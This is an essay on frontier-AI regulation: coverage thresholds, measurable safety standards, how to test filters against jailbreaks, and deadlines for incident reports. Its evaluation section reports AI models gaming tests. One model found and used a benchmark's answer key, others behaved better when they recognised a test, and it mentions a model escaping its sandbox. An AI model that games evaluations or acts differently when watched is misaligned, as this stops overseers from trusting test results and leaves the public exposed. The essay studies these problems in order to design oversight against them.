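The more developers a frontier-AI law covers, the more thinly the regulator must spread its staff. Eighty inspectors would be enough for a permanent team at each of five developers, but if the law covered fifty, each developer would get only one or two inspectors. If the law covers too few developers, the regulator may have no authority over the next company whose model gets out of its test environment. Most laws use a threshold for training compute (the total computing used to train a model) to decide which developers are covered, and revenue or spending to decide which of them have heavier duties.

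### Training compute

During training, a computer predicts the next piece of a text, measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly, over and over. All of this is simple arithmetic, and one addition or multiplication counts as one operation. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 150 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

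Compute became the usual test for coverage partly because developers have to book chips ahead of time, so they know in advance how much compute a model will use. A law can therefore apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Compute also roughly tracks capability among models of the same generation. CSIS traces the test to President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose threshold most state bills still use.

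If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and reaching 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, paired similar sums with those thresholds.

Compute is a poor guide to danger when methods improve, because a later model can do the same things with less compute. Governor Newsom made this point in his veto message, warning that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". New York's legislators tried to cover small models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, but dropped the provision from the final law. CSIS notes that it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

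Outsiders also cannot measure compute well. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Yet EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at around 10²⁷. The list is probably short because developers disclose so little. A regulator should therefore require developers to report each model's compute, and should be able to check the reports against their computing bills.

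### Revenue, spending and capability

A revenue threshold is easy to verify and spares most startups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a threshold of $100 million a year to SB 53 for that reason, and the final law uses $500 million. But a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that trains a frontier model on investors' money before it has sold anything.

A spending test would catch that laboratory. Michigan's bill HB 4668 would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous year. The second figure matters because a cheap final training run can follow hundreds of expensive experiments. Companies will argue about which spending counts, so the FRONTIER Act, also a bill, would count spending regardless of how they record it in their accounts, and would include spending by affiliates.

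The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the initiative that proposed California's AI commission, included four size tests for companies with a substantial presence in the state: a valuation above $10 billion, over $1 billion raised for AI, over $500 million a year in AI research spending, and over $500 million a year in AI revenue. A company would have met the size requirement by passing any two. This is harder to avoid than a single threshold, although private valuations can be out of date or too high.

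Measured capability is closest to what the public cares about, but somebody has to test a model before a capability threshold can apply to it, and a developer that tests its model poorly may conclude that the law doesn't cover it. The EU deals with this by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that seems just as dangerous. An abandoned draft of SB 53 would have made California's attorney general ask the legislature for a new law first, which CSIS calls slower but more democratic.

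The European combination seems the best of these. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers must identify themselves, and evidence about a model to impose duties that its size alone would not trigger.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. The U.S. House of Representatives text measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

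| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
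| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Only the largest companies would therefore have an outside body judge the rules themselves.

The upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework, audit or registration. If it released nothing, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and the government might first hear of it through an incident report. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model, but the laboratory would have no IVO with a duty to warn him. Congress could close this gap by requiring either high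 revenue or high spending, or by adopting California's two-out-of-four test.

The Under Secretary can raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models that become dangerous.

### One developer under four laws

Tarn, an invented company, sells a coding assistant in Europe and the United States. Its current model took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 0.8 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or 3.5 × 10²⁵ in all. Tarn earns $200 million a year and spends $350 million a year on frontier AI research. Its next model will take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

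SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, some of its duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads AB 1 as lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office.

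| Law | Tarn's current model | Tarn's next model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Presumed systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same |
| SB 53 (enacted) | Outside the law | Transparency and incident reports, but not the duties of a large developer |
| AB 1 (bill) | Large developer: risk assessments and state-assigned evaluators | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outside the law | Large developer: framework, yearly audit, registration, but no IVO |

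Tarn's three-year totals are $600 million in revenue and $1.05 billion in spending, so it would just enter the FRONTIER Act's middle tier once it began training its next model. In California, Tarn has no duties under SB 53, but AB 1 would put evaluators in its offices even if the company and its current model stayed the same.

That seems too strict for a developer using about a thirtieth of the compute of the leading models. Tarn could probably afford the evaluators, but qualified people are scarce, and the state would do better to send them to the frontier companies unless tests showed that Tarn's model was unusually dangerous. Incident reports are much cheaper, and it makes sense to require them from Tarn now.

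### Whether thresholds favour large companies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers and help established ones. Compliance has fixed costs. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, Tarn would pay 2.5% of its revenue, while a company earning $5 billion would pay 0.1%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

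Falling computing prices are a problem for fixed thresholds. If computing halves in price every two years, a $14 million training run will cost $3.5 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. But the same trend puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more companies, so a threshold that always rises with the industry could leave out some companies that have them. An Illinois bill, SB 3261, includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk.

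Tiered rules answer much of the objection about cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture* that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups can benefit the whole industry. Mowshowitz adds that California's new bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. Illinois's SB 315 also covers only the largest developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes their support as a sign that compliance will not be onerous. A law that exempts small competitors does not raise their costs, even if established companies like it because they already follow its rules.

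A company like Tarn, which is growing into the expensive tier, is most at risk. The FRONTIER Act would give it 90 days from first qualifying as large to publish a framework and hire an auditor. That deadline is tight but manageable, because a company can tell in advance that its spending will reach a billion dollars.

Sacks also fears that compulsory testing would create queues and handicap the United States against China. Queues depend on whether a law requires approval before release. The transparency and incident duties in the table do not, so they create no queue. Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replies instead that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but the comparison is weak because a restaurant does not need $140 million of computing to open.

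### Training, internal use and release

A rule that applies only at release is simple to enforce because a release is public and has a date, but it would not have covered the summer's incidents and would never have applied to Anthropic's internal research model. Developers also use unreleased models to write their own software and run research, where the models may have access to valuable systems with fewer people watching.

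Enacted laws provide uneven coverage. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses, so a model used only inside the company that developed it may not be covered. SB 53 requires incident reports, but Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold.

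The bills go further in regulating internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must normally send the government a summary of internal risks every three months. The IVO's work and the Secretary's emergency power also cover internal use. AB 1 would require a developer to assess a model's catastrophic risk before using it internally, and again before release. A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers wait before using new models for AI research and limit the share of their computing that goes to such research.

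It is hard to decide when internal use begins, because a training run produces many intermediate versions of a model and engineers test them constantly. Requiring a full risk assessment for each test would make training extremely slow, but exempting all testing would exempt the activity that went wrong in the summer. A sensible rule would require secure containment from the first test, and a full assessment before ordinary staff can use the model and before it connects to outside systems or acts for long periods without supervision.

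### Foreign developers and open weights

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sold Americans access to a frontier model would have to file the same reports as OpenAI. The EU similarly covers providers in its market. Such rules work best against companies with customers or assets that a regulator can reach, and a foreign developer that just posts its weights online may have neither.

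A regulator would then have to act through the companies that host or sell the model. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters, but the enacted state laws do not. A FRONTIER Act emergency order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert" with the developer. The order probably wouldn't cover a cloud company that downloaded the weights on its own.

The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a deployment and lists it as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that had previously only sold access would therefore need a new risk assessment and transparency report before publishing the weights. However, it could publish the report at the same time. That timing is tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so the regulator should receive the report some weeks earlier.

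Lawmakers must also decide how to treat someone who modifies another developer's model. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training, without clearly separating who paid for which. A university that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open-weight model might therefore technically become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat the modifier as a new provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. That threshold would exempt the university, but it would also exempt someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards, so laws against misuse would have to cover that person.

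### State law and federal preemption

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the Act targets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

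The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would go much further, overriding any state law "specifically regulating" model development. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody can reliably predict how courts would interpret it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks its preemption makes it harmful as written. He would accept a "one-to-one" trade, in which Congress replaces state audit, transparency and incident rules with strong federal ones. His main reason is capacity. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and auditors paid by developers may compete by being lenient.

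The FRONTIER Act, introduced after Bullock wrote, comes close to that trade. It would probably preempt AB 1's requirements for embedded evaluators and 24-hour incident reports, but California's emergency orders might survive because they are not plainly about transparency, audits or reporting. The state could then stop a model but would have lost its own means of learning when to do so. The federal bill would partly make up for this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal incident reports and IVO referrals.

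If preemption took effect at once, developers could also be under neither state nor federal rules until the federal duties began. Large developers would not need a safety framework until a year after enactment, and very large ones would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

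## Writing safety standards that can be measured

Inspectors need requirements precise enough to tell whether a developer has broken them. The EU's Code of Practice calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". An auditor could attack a model for a month, get past its safeguards twice, and still not know whether the developer had complied.

### What an enforceable standard contains

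An enforceable standard has six parts. Take the rule that a computer on which a model practises cyberattacks must have no connection to the public internet. A full version might look like this:

1. The thing measured is any connection from a test machine to an outside address.
2. The method is a program that tries to reach a list of outside addresses by every route open to the model.
3. The pass mark is that no attempt succeeds.
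4. The allowed uncertainty is none from sampling, because the program runs on every machine before every test.
5. The testers are engineers who do not work on the evaluation, and an auditor repeats the check without warning.
6. After a failure, the developer stops the test at once and reports the open connection within a day.

Drafters can easily forget the fourth part. If one of a developer's 400 test machines has an open connection, an auditor who checks 60 at random has an 85% chance of missing it. One misunderstanding about a connection was enough to cause Anthropic's incidents, so a sample would be a poor check here.

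A pass mark means little unless the standard also specifies how to test for it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards. To check the claim, an outsider would need the set of jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the rules for grading answers, and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and do not publish the grading rules.

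### Outcomes, safeguards and processes

An outcome standard limits the harm itself. It might, for example, forbid a developer's models from entering anyone else's computers without permission. The developer can choose how to comply, and a breach is fairly easy to recognise afterwards. Such standards suit harms that are frequent and small enough to count, such as leaks of users' data. They are a poor main defence against catastrophic risk, because the regulator wouldn't learn that a developer had failed until the catastrophe happened.

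A safeguard standard measures a particular defence, such as a filter that blocks questions about making weapons. Testers can check the filter by attacking it before release, without waiting for harm to occur. These standards work best when engineers understand the defence well. A standard that requires a specific technique becomes outdated when better ones exist, so it should specify what the filter must block and leave the design to the developer.

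A process standard covers how people work. It might require someone outside the product team to approve each release, or the developer to keep a record of every test. Auditors can check compliance from documents and interviews, which makes process standards useful for risks that nobody can yet measure well, such as a model escaping its developer's control. But a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model. If the paperwork is always perfect while incidents continue, the regulator is probably relying too much on process.

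The EU's Code of Practice relies heavily on process requirements. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits it with turning the AI Act's general requirements into concrete standards, which is a fair description of its provisions on working methods. The Code lists qualifications for the people who test models and suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most kinds of evaluation. But it sets few numerical targets for the results. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version.

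### Letting developers set the pass mark

California's SB 53 lets companies set their own level of safety. According to the Legislature's analysis, large frontier developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which first set out the idea of "trust but verify", points out that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. Early rules may therefore lock in poor methods, but Ziosi and colleagues warn in the Carnegie report that waiting could leave the public exposed. If companies try different methods and disclose the evidence, legislators will have a better basis for later rules.

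But a law that penalises broken promises makes precise promises risky. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its model completes more than 60% of a named set of cyberattack tasks, and another promises to "take appropriate measures" if risks grow. The Attorney General has a clear way to prove a violation by the first developer but almost no way to prove one by the second, even though the second developer's models may be more dangerous. California could check whether the law is rewarding vagueness by counting the numerical thresholds in each new version of the frameworks and seeing whether the count falls once enforcement begins.

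The European Code reduces this problem without taking the choice away from developers. Signing is voluntary and gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published online by the Future of Life Institute, requires a developer to define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, with at least one tier above the model's present level. The developer must then explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or somebody defeats the safeguards. The developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk is acceptable under those criteria.

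CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must define the risk tiers in advance. They can choose how much risk to accept, but they cannot quietly accept more as a launch date approaches. This is an improvement over a promise to be careful, although developers can still revise their frameworks. The Code requires a changelog with reasons for each revision, so the AI Office would at least see if a developer raised a tier two weeks before a release.

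Two developers can also define measurable but very different tiers for the same risk. One might refuse to release a model that helps a novice with several steps of making a pathogen, while another refuses only if the model can guide the novice through the whole process. The AI Office receives the unredacted frameworks, so it can compare them and ask the more permissive company to justify the difference.

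### Letting the state set a minimum

In November 2026 California's government recommended a new approach in which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testers would check compliance during training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not binding, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

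*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is more detailed. It would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. Each framework would have to address five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive cyber capability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. For each area, the developer would state how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, when it notifies the government, and which test results or model behaviours require it to act.

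ARI separates compliance, whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy, whether that framework protects the public well enough. A company that promises to ask its model ten easy questions about viruses before release, and then asks them, has complied with a plainly inadequate framework. An inspector can check compliance against a document, but judging adequacy requires a view of how much protection the public should have. ARI would let approved private bodies help check compliance, but only the government would ever judge adequacy.

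Under ARI's plan, the minimum could never fall from one cycle to the next. This would prevent developers from weakening their commitments in response to a competitor doing so, which is a serious problem when companies set their own rules. But the regulator will sometimes choose a bad minimum, such as requiring a filter that blocks a great deal of vaccine research and stops few attackers. ARI would allow a looser technical requirement if advances in safety science justified it and the public's safety margin did not shrink. To use that exception, the regulator would have to compare the margin before and after the change, and for many risks there is no way to measure it.

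Minimum standards set by the state seem most justified where testers can already get a clear answer, as with containment, the security of model weights, and the strength of filters. Tests for loss of control are much weaker, so the case is stronger there for the European method of making developers commit to their own measurable limits. If every developer passes every requirement for two years while serious incidents continue, the regulator has probably set the minimums too low by writing down what companies were already doing.

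### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would combine the Under Secretary's minimum requirements with a broad test of adequacy. An IVO would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

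Some weighing of this kind is unavoidable, since no developer can reduce the risk to zero. Drug regulators also compare benefits with risks, but they usually have clinical trials that measure both in the same patients. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

Suppose two IVOs assess the same model. They have the same test results, and they agree that the model will bring $20 billion of benefits a year. For simplicity, the only harm they count is deaths, and they value each at $10 million.

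| | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Cost if it happens | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Verdict against $20 billion of benefits | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The two IVOs' estimates of the expected cost differ by a factor of 10,000, and neither can prove the other wrong because both are guessing about an event that has never happened. Better tests of the model would narrow the gap somewhat, but much of the disagreement is about how many people would try to misuse it and how well hospitals and police would respond.

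The two IVOs could also disagree about benefits. If users could switch to a competitor's model that is 95% as useful, this model might add only $1 billion a year. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the total or the added benefit, or over what period.

Even when assessors agree, the criterion can lead to a conclusion that most people would reject. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. At $10 million a death, an incident that killed 51 people would cost $510 million. On a simple calculation, annual benefits of $20 billion would outweigh 39 such incidents a year. The bill does not require this calculation, but it provides no other way to weigh benefits against harms. It also leaves out whether a cheap additional safeguard would have prevented most of the deaths. British workplace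 law is better on this point because it requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when the business is very useful.

The disagreement matters more because each IVO would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applied for a licence, and the developer would choose which IVO to hire. A developer could therefore look for one whose assumptions suited it. The Under Secretary must approve each IVO's plan and can set minimum requirements for assessments, so could send every applicant the same test results before granting licences and compare their verdicts. If half approve the model and half reject it, the criterion is too vague to decide real cases. Congress could keep the weighing of benefits and risks as the law's general aim and have the Under Secretary translate it into fixed limits that an IVO can test.

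### Turning "robust" into a number

Suppose a model knows enough biology to help somebody make a weapon, and its developer relies on a filter to block dangerous requests. "The filter must be robust" could become the following rule:

| Part of the standard | Text |
|---|---|
| Thing measured | The share of attacks that obtain a useful answer to a dangerous question |
| Method | The testers draw attacks at random from a large, varied collection and try them on the version the public will use; two biologists grade each answer |
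| Pass mark | Fewer than 1 attack in 100 succeeds |
| Allowed uncertainty | The result supports that claim with 95% confidence |
| Who tests | An outside laboratory that the regulator approves |
| After a failure | The developer does not release the model until it has improved the filter and passed a test with new attacks |

The testers now need to know how many attacks to try. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacks are independent, then:

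chance of seeing no successes in n attacks = (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking 300 in a row, and a worse filter has a smaller chance. So if testers try 300 attacks and none gets through, they can say with 95% confidence that the filter lets through less than about 1% of attacks.

For other pass marks, the number of clean trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If two biologists each spend ten minutes on an answer, grading 300 answers takes 100 hours of work, while grading 30,000 takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader would be much cheaper, but the testers must also measure how often it makes mistakes. If it misses one dangerous answer in five,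 300 trials with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about 1.25%, rather than 1%.

Requiring zero successful attacks can also fail good filters. A filter that fails once in 1,000 attacks is ten times better than the pass mark, yet it has about a 26% chance of letting through at least one attack in 300. A regulator can avoid most of these wrongful failures with a larger test. With 775 attacks, the standard could allow up to three successes and still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the good filter would pass about 99% of the time. The regulator must set the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand, or a developer could keep testing until the results happened to pass.

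The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to 300, since a filter that detects the trick will probably block them all. The standard should specify how many different methods of attack the collection contains and how the testers choose among them.

### Why attackers are not random trials

Testing a filter on attacks drawn at random from a collection estimates how often it fails against a typical one, but a real attacker looks for one that works. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a program that makes 20,000 independent attempts has about an 86% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also learn from near misses and share what they find. Once someone publishes a method that always works, the average failure rate over last month's attacks is a poor measure of the risk.

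The standard therefore needs a second test, in which skilled people search for a weakness. The Code of Practice requires testers to be as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. A regulator could turn that into a rule requiring ten specialists, with the same software as a well-equipped attacker, to each spend 20 working days trying to get past the filter. The model would fail if anyone found a single method that gets useful answers to most of the questions on a list of dangerous questions.

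A pass would show that 200 days of skilled work had not been enough. It would not give a failure rate or rule out that a larger or luckier team would succeed with a little more time. A standard should therefore also cover what happens after someone succeeds. It might give the developer 24 hours to detect and block a new method, and inspectors could check this by using a new method themselves without warning. This second line of defence would not exist for a model whose weights are public, because the developer would have no filter left to update.

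### Whether a test measures the right thing

A large sample makes a result more precise, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements. The test has to measure the intended property and resemble the way people use the model, and the conclusion must not go further than the results support.

Testing agents is especially difficult because a model may take hundreds of steps in a simulated office or computer network. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that these tests are a useful indication of what a model can do, but that researchers overstate how valid and precise the results are. According to the paper, a score is incomplete unless the testers report how far graders agree with each other, how closely the simulation matches reality, and why they chose that measure. The paper also says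 that existing benchmarks may not measure what regulations such as the AI Act require, in which case agreement between graders would be a secondary concern.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, while answering difficult research questions, worked out that they probably came from the BrowseComp benchmark. It found the answer key and used it, so its score no longer measured only its research ability.

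Anthropic has also looked for signs of this recognition in the patterns of numbers its models compute while working. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the company found signs consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems on one software benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1%. These figures do not show whether recognising a test changed the models' behaviour.

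An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, provides more direct evidence about behaviour. A model took more covert actions against its instructions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the good behaviour in the original tests therefore seems to have depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo found a related problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6, which mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursued what its developers intended.

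A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass a standard it should fail. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a standard allows a model to scheme against its users in at most 10% of cases, and the model does so in 5% of tests. It appears to pass, but if it schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the true rate is 25%, well above the limit. More tests of the same kind would measure the 5% rate more precisely but would not reveal the difference.

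One proposal is to give the model the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that closely copies ordinary use, and report the difference in results. A regulator could require this and apply the pass mark to the worse result. Averaging the two results would hide the difference, because a model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use would average 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

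This method is limited because a capable model may also recognise the imitation of ordinary use. For some tasks, such as an elaborate invented plot to sabotage a company, testers may not be able to build a believable ordinary version. Vishwarupe and colleagues would then treat the safety claim as undetermined. That is scientifically correct, but a regulator still has to decide whether the developer may release the model. The standard should set a rule for such cases in advance, perhaps requiring tighter limits on what the model can access and closer monitoring until better evidence exists.

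Failing a safety test is much more reliable evidence than passing one. If a model breaks out of its test environment, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions. If it stays inside, it may be unable to escape, but it may also have had no reason to try or have recognised the test. A regulator can therefore act on a clear failure with some confidence, but should treat a pass as one piece of evidence alongside the safeguards and the developer's records.

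### Secret questions and published methods

When a company's ability to sell a product depends on a test score, the company will work to raise that score. If its engineers know the test questions, they can train the model on them, and the model will pass without becoming safer. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, because a team that tries twenty versions of a filter and keeps the one that scores best on a familiar test will gradually fit the filter to that test.

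Outside testers usually run their questions on the developer's computers, so the developer could learn the questions from its logs. Under the Code of Practice, developers need permission to train on outside evaluators' test runs and, in required external evaluations, to store or analyse them. An auditor would have to check the logs and training data to know whether a company had complied.

Secret questions help the regulator detect when a developer has fitted its safeguards to published tests. If a filter lets through 0.5% of the attacks in a published collection but 6% of new attacks that experts consider equally difficult, the developer has most likely fitted the filter to the published attacks. Some questions should also remain secret because a list of effective ways to obtain weapons instructions would itself be dangerous.

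If the regulator kept its tests completely secret, a developer that failed one could not tell whether the questions were unfair or the graders mistaken, and the public could not tell whether the regulator had treated companies alike. The complaint about hidden jailbreaks in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* applies equally to government and company tests.

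The regulator can avoid most of this by publishing the method and keeping only the current questions secret. Developers would know what the test measures, how the testers choose attacks, how they grade answers, and how many failures the standard allows. They could practise on retired questions. A second laboratory could hold a sealed copy of the current questions and repeat part of the test if a company disputed the result. Publication would also constrain the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary of Commerce had published relevant methods, the Secretary would have to apply them before making the finding needed for an emergency order, and include the assessment with the finding.

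Publishing even the method behind a test can help a developer train to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if testers disclose exactly how they detect signs that a model has recognised a test, training may remove the signs without changing the behaviour. They recommend withholding some parts of the method and replacing those parts regularly. The regulator will also need a steady supply of new questions. If a specialist takes two hours to write and check each one, a new set of 300 takes 600 hours. A regulator that reuses old sets to save money should expect scores to rise whether or not the models become safer.

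## Compelling developers to provide information

Most of the evidence about whether a developer meets a standard is in the developer's files or known only to its staff. A regulator can obtain it through registration, routine reports, incident reports, targeted requests, interviews, and protected disclosures by staff. The regulator would probably build these channels in that order, because the early ones take little work and help it decide where to use the later ones.

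### Registration and routine reports

Through registration, the regulator learns that a model exists and whom to call about it. This matters most for models that a developer uses only internally. In the EU, providers have to tell the Commission once they learn that a model in development will rank among the most advanced, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The AI Act gives them two weeks. A useful register entry would include the model's training compute, where it runs, and the phone number of somebody who can shut it down at night. Registration has failed if a company announces a frontier model that is missing from the register.

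Routine reports reveal gradual changes that never produce an incident. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 has large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but the law lets them propose another reasonable schedule. If Tarn, the invented coding company, reported that the number of agents it leaves running overnight without supervision had grown from 40 to 4,000 in a year, the regulator would know where to send its inspectors, even if Tarn had broken no rule.

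The developer writes these summaries and decides what to emphasise, so the regulator should also ask every developer for a few numbers, counted in the same way. If a company's reports barely change from quarter to quarter while its models change a great deal, that suggests nobody is taking the reports seriously.

### Incident reports and their deadlines

Incident reports let the regulator learn of a failure while there may still be time to limit the damage. Lawmakers disagree widely about how quickly developers should file them.

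| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (enacted) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Normally 72 hours |
| AB 1 (bill) | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |

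A fifteen-day deadline gives a company time to write a careful account, but an AI agent can attack many organisations in an afternoon, so a report on the fifteenth day would come too late to warn them. With a one-hour deadline, the company may know only that something is wrong when it reports.

A regulator can get both early warning and a full explanation by asking developers to report incidents in stages. The developer could phone within an hour if lives are at risk, send a short written notice within 24 hours, and explain the causes within 30 days. European data-protection law already works roughly like this, with a first notice within 72 hours and further details as the company learns them. SB 53 makes the later stage optional. According to the text Counsel Stack publishes, a developer "may" amend its first report, which needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable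 incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Emergency officials would also want to know which model was responsible, who else might be affected, and whether the danger had ended.

SB 53's 24-hour notice may also bypass the Office of Emergency Services. The developer must send it to an "appropriate" authority, which can be the police, so the office might hear nothing for two weeks. The law could require the developer to send the office a copy.

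All of these deadlines depend on when the clock starts, which under SB 53 is when the developer discovers the incident. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A clock that started at discovery would not have counted those days. A better rule would start the clock when an employee has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, even if nobody has yet confirmed the cause.

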